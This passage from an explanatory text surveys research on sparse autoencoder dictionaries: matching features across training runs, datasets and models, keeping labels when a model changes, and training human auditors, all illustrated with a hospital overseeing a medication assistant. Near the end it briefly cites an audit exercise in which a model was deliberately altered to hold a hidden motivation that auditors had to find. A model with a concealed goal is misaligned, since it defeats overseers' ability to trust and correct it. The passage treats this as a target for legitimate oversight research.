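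Measuring the joint figure directly is better than multiplying three separate ones. The hospital can plant errors in copies of 200 real orders, run them through the whole system with the dispenser in simulation, and record which stages reveal each error. If the true share that the overseer can follow is about half, an estimate from 200 orders will usually be within seven percentage points of it. The planted errors need to vary, and should include wrong units, misplaced decimal points, similar drug names and drawers restocked in a different order. If all 200 orders contained the same unit error, the result would mostly depend on whether the dictionary has a feature for pounds.

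## Moving an audit from one vocabulary to another

If the hospital keeps a dictionary for each field, an overseer who follows an order from the note to the dispenser has to change dictionaries. Overseers also have to change when the hospital retrains a dictionary or replaces a model. Each time, someone has to work out which of the old labels, alarms and findings still apply. The auditors may also have to adjust, because a pharmacist who can read clinical features can't necessarily read features for code.

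### Matching two dictionaries of the same model

Suppose the hospital trains a new dictionary on the same layer of its assistant's model and wants to keep its alarm for pounds. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the third feature in the old one is unrelated to the third in the new one. But both sets of directions lie in the same activation space, so the overseer can compare them by cosine. For directions of length one, the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries.

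We use the three old directions from the toy example and three new ones: "child being weighed" at (0.36, 0.8, 0.48, 0), "body measurements" at (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0) and "imperial units" at (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8).

| Old feature | Child being weighed | Body measurements | Imperial units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Patient is a child | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Weight is in pounds | 0.29 | 0 | 0.64 |

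If the overseer picks the closest new feature for each old one, "child being weighed" inherits two labels and "body measurements" gets none. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. In the toy example, the algorithm pairs "body weight" with "body measurements", "patient is a child" with "child being weighed", and "weight is in pounds" with "imperial units". The total similarity is 2.30, compared with 1.66 for the next best assignment.

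The algorithm pairs every feature with another, even when the match is poor, so the overseer also needs a threshold. Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm once on the feature directions and once on the encoder weights. They count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call the rest orphans. The pounds feature would be an orphan, since its best cosine is 0.64.

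The overseer should compare the two features' activations on the same inputs before concluding that the new dictionary has lost the concept. Suppose 20 of 100 notes give a weight in pounds, and the old feature is active on exactly those. The new feature, "imperial units", is active on the same 20 and on another 20 that mention only a height in inches, so the correlation between the two features is 0.61. An alarm moved to the new feature would catch every weight in pounds, but half of its alerts would be about height. A pharmacist might accept that if the alarm didn't keep the old feature's label.

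Matching features by their activations can also mislead. In a clinic where only children's notes use pounds, a feature for "child" could have almost the same activity as one for "pounds". The new dictionary may also represent pounds with several features, so no single feature will match well. The pairs of notes that differ only in the unit help with both problems because they show whether any features in the new dictionary respond to the unit itself.

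### How much depends on chance

Two training runs can produce very different dictionaries even if they use the same text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a very small open model, and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The dictionaries shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

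Orphans were less interpretable on average, but some had good labels. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a label score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Adding more runs reduced the share of orphans only slowly. Across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no partner in the other eight.

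Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they used the same random seed for every dictionary in the collection, so good agreement between two of these dictionaries may partly reflect their common starting point.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, an old and small model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs on average. Their matching rule was looser, though, because it compared only feature directions and let several features match the same one. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

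The unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Their labels were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. Switching off stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Yet the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space. The runs seem to divide this region into features differently, so a concept can still be represented after retraining even if its original feature does not reappear.

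This is reassuring for someone studying how GPT-2 works in general, but less so for a pharmacist, because pounds are rare too, and losing them would hardly affect either average. A hospital that relies on a single feature should check whether that feature reappears in a few other runs. If it doesn't, a probe trained on labelled notes is a safer basis for the alarm.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose one way to make dictionaries more consistent. They pool the features from several runs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new dictionary from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a normal one and had far fewer unstable features. But a hospital that selected features this way could discard a rare feature it needs.

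*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes how the dictionary is trained. Before every update of the dictionary, the method searches for the best feature strengths for each activation, whereas a normal SAE calculates them all in one pass. This search is much like the slower encoding that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested on new combinations of concepts. The method also corrects the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes, and discourages features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

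Choi and colleagues tested the method on four small vision and language models, where matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six existing SAE designs, but only 1.9% above the best of them. Agreement between feature strengths improved more, to 13.3% above the best existing design. The method needs more compute, and they did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

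High agreement can be misleading. When Choi and colleagues left out the rule against similar directions, agreement on the vision model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but nearly half of the 12,288 features were duplicates. More consistent dictionaries did recover more of the true features in artificial data, but on a real model, two runs could agree because both missed the same concept.

### Dictionaries trained on different text

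A dictionary for notes and one for programs differ by more than their random seeds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of what the two should have in common. They assume that a model's representations are sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. Under further assumptions about the data, they prove that a well-trained dictionary with m features recovers atomic feature i whenever

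pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these fractions over all atomic features except the m most common. Two dictionaries should therefore share the features that occur often in both kinds of text.

Suppose C × T(m) is 0.001 for both of the hospital's dictionaries, and the model represents pounds in one note in 100 and one program in 100,000. The theorem guarantees a pounds feature in the medical dictionary but not in the code dictionary. If the auditor moves from notes to programs and finds no matching feature for "weight is in pounds", the concept may have been too rare in the code dictionary's training text. The missing feature doesn't show that the model ignores units when it writes code.

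To test the theory, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on two large text embedders. They compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text, such as data built from Wikipedia and data from other sources. Depending on the pair of collections, 26–59% of the features had a match in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At most 15% of principal components, which come from a standard method that doesn't require sparsity, had such a match.

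They also found that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had partners in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. A hospital that enlarges its dictionary can therefore probably keep most of its labels for common concepts, despite the splitting that researchers saw in Claude 3 Sonnet. These results come from models that produce one vector for a whole text, and none of the comparisons was between medicine and code. Medical notes and code may have less in common than Wikipedia and other web text do.

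### Matching features across models

The assistant and the dispenser run different models, so the overseer can't compare their directions. Even closely related models can have activations of different lengths. An activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. If the lengths were equal, the first number in one model's activations would still have no particular relation to the first number in the other's. The overseer needs something both models share, and the simplest choice is the input.

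Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran pairs of language models on the same text. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose strength rose and fell most closely with it. They then dropped feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or had no top keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the feature pairs remained.

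The surviving features were arranged similarly in the two models. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a measure of how well the two sets of directions line up after suitable linear transformations was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195. The models therefore seem to share a core of concepts, but an overseer who moved labels this way would be unable to transfer most of them. The Gemma comparisons also used only 22,500 tokens of web text, far too few to match a concept as rare as pounds.

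Lan and colleagues compared only models that divide text into the same tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) removes this restriction. Jiralerspong and Bricken read through both models' tokens until they cover the same stretch of text, then take one activation from each model at that point. They used 100 million such pairs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of both models.

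A crosscoder can flag features that seem to belong to only one model, and an auditor looking for differences would naturally start with those. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many of these features represent concepts both models share. A feature with no counterpart is therefore no more conclusive in a comparison between models than it is within a single model.

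Joint training can also cover more than two models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. At each step, they picked one model i at random, used its encoder to turn its activations into a list of strengths z, and reconstructed the activations of every model j from that same list:

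loss = ‖A₁ − zD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − zD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − zD₃‖

A is a model's activations and D is its set of feature directions. Each model has its own D, but a feature must help reconstruct all three models' activations to lower the loss much.

More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, while others were active only in DINOv2, including ones for lines that converge towards a vanishing point. When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the joint dictionary with a separate dictionary for each model, only 23–38% of the joint dictionary's features had a counterpart, even with a cosine threshold of 0.5. If the hospital replaced three separate dictionaries with a joint one, it would therefore have to label most of the features again.

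### Keeping the labels when the model changes

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a vocabulary that would still work after a change of model. It trains one dictionary for four open language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and feature directions. Half of the training steps use all four models together to select which features are active for a piece of text. The other half use a single model to select them for all four, which lets an overseer later read one model without running the other three.

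The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When each of the four models independently selected 128 features for the same text, all four had about 59 in common.

Ognev and colleagues scored how clearly a label identifies its feature, from 0 to 1, and required a score of at least 0.9 in one or more models. Only 17% of the labels written for the shared features passed, but those carried over fairly well, averaging 0.85 across all four models. Separate dictionaries weren't easier to label under the same procedure, so sharing doesn't seem to be the cause of the low pass rate.

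They then froze the dictionary and attached each new model by training only an encoder, a set of directions and the offsets for it. The frozen dictionary explained 1% more variance for Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after they had trained the dictionary, than the model's own dictionary did. If this also works for larger models, it weakens one of the main arguments against specialised vocabularies, which is that everything has to be labelled again for every new model. The hospital could pay pharmacists to check the medical labels once, then attach each new assistant to the same labelled dictionary.

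Some checks would still be necessary because the shared dictionary comes from English web text and one late layer of each model, so its performance on clinical notes or code is unknown. The same feature can also affect two models' outputs differently. Scores for this effect had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. A label may therefore be unreliable for steering the new assistant even if it is good enough for interpreting it.

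Moving the audit to the dispenser is harder still because the dispenser never reads the doctor's note. The hospital could use whole orders as the shared inputs and look for features that are active on the same orders in both models. But if amoxicillin is always in drawer 4, the assistant's feature for amoxicillin will match the dispenser's feature for drawer 4 perfectly. Technicians would need to move some medicines to different drawers before anyone could trust the match.

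### How many concepts a person can use at once

Even a perfect match between dictionaries leaves the auditor with a new list of labels to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who showed how much image labels depend on the dataset, also tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the three groups that used concepts, each person looked at ten images, marked which concepts from a list were present, and guessed which of four scene types a model had predicted. On-screen explanations showed how each concept counted for or against each type. A fourth group saw example images of each type instead.

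| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8 and recognised a smaller share of the concepts present, but their predictions were no better. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts.

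This is a limit on how many concepts a person should have to check at once. The dictionary can still contain a million features if the software shows only a few, but then how the software chooses those few matters a lot. A TopK dictionary with 64 active features per token exceeds the limit on a single word of a note. If the software displays only the eight strongest, it could easily leave out "weight is in pounds", which has a strength of 1 in the toy example.

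The participants were mostly unfamiliar with machine learning and were looking for everyday objects. Pharmacists might manage a longer list of drug concepts, which they know well, and a shorter list of programming concepts. An AI auditor can read far more labels than a person can, but it still depends on their accuracy. It could miss the feature for Italy that Kantamneni and colleagues found under a label about researchers' names.

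### Teaching people concepts they have no word for

Moving to an unfamiliar vocabulary is harder when the concepts are new. The clinicians in Bouchacourt and Brison's study could apply the best medical labels, but those labels described things they already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts that AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

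Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that had as few non-zero numbers as possible and could explain a planned series of moves. They kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that another AI agent could learn them and use them to solve a task, and that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones. For each remaining concept, they selected chess positions in which it mattered.

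Four grandmasters who had won world titles tried to solve such positions before and after studying AlphaZero's moves, and all four improved. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. A hospital could do the same by giving pharmacists twenty notes on which an unfamiliar feature is active and twenty similar ones on which it isn't, then testing them on new notes. The test matters because people readily see patterns in a feature's top examples, even when the feature is a random direction.

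The four grandmasters were not typical learners, however. They were among the world's best players, and they were learning about a game they had studied all their lives. A pharmacist moving to code would start with much less relevant knowledge, and the study doesn't show how the grandmasters would have done at Go.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will also need new words. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word for a machine's concept can mislead. If researchers find a feature that tracks something like sentiment and call it "sentiment", they will tend to assume it matches the human idea. A new word reminds them that they still have to find out what the word means. It also gives them a short name for the concept that they can combine with other words.

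Hewitt and colleagues tried this on a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary and training only the vectors that represent them. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. They used a third, which stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, to study which answers the model prefers.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but reply that communication would be very slow if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. They also expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen as models improve, not close by itself, because a model that surpasses people will have more concepts that people lack.

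The "body weight" features that miss pounds and the robot features that track a drawer support their warning about familiar words well. But inventing words for all of these would mean that pharmacists, engineers and regulators each have to learn them, and a word for one dictionary's feature may be useless after the next training run. When a model's concept is close to a human one, a hospital could keep the familiar word, mark it as the model's version, as in "child (model)", and note where the two differ. A new word is worth introducing if the concept keeps reappearing across runs and no short description fits it.

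### Auditors who change fields

In recent audit exercises, auditors seem to do better with tools that produce sentences, which require less learning than a list of features. In Anthropic's exercise with the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, auditors with written descriptions of activations found the hidden motivation far more often than those with only other interpretability tools. But sentences don't guarantee success, since the AI agent that used Karvonen and colleagues' oracle usually failed to notice that the advice it was auditing was bad.

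These exercises compared tools. They didn't train auditors in one field's vocabulary and then move them to another, so they can't show how much of an auditor's skill would carry over. The chess study is only indirect evidence, since its experts didn't move outside chess.

An experiment could measure this directly with four groups of auditors, assigned at random from people with similar backgrounds:

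| Group | Practises on | Vocabulary during practice | Vocabulary for the final audit of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Notes | Medical | Code |
| B | Programs | Code | Code |
| C | Notes | General | General |
| D | Programs | General | General |

All four groups would finish by auditing the same programs, some with planted faults and some without. The difference between B and A measures how much worse auditors do after moving to a new field when each field has its own vocabulary. The difference between D and C measures the same effect with a general vocabulary. If B finds 50% of the faults and A finds 30%, while D finds 45% and C finds 40%, the general vocabulary makes the move much easier, although the specialists in group B still do best.

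The researchers would first have to check that both vocabularies can express every planted fault. Otherwise, they might blame an auditor for missing a fault that the vocabulary can't describe. They should also count false alarms on the programs without faults, since an auditor who reports a fault every time would catch all the planted ones.

If auditors find around 40% of the faults and the two losses differ by 20 percentage points, each group would need roughly 190 independent audits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI agents could complete all 760 quickly. But they were trained on a lot of text about both medicine and programming, so they may lose less than a pharmacist would by changing fields. The hospital would still need to repeat the experiment with its own staff, probably with several audits per person and a less precise result.
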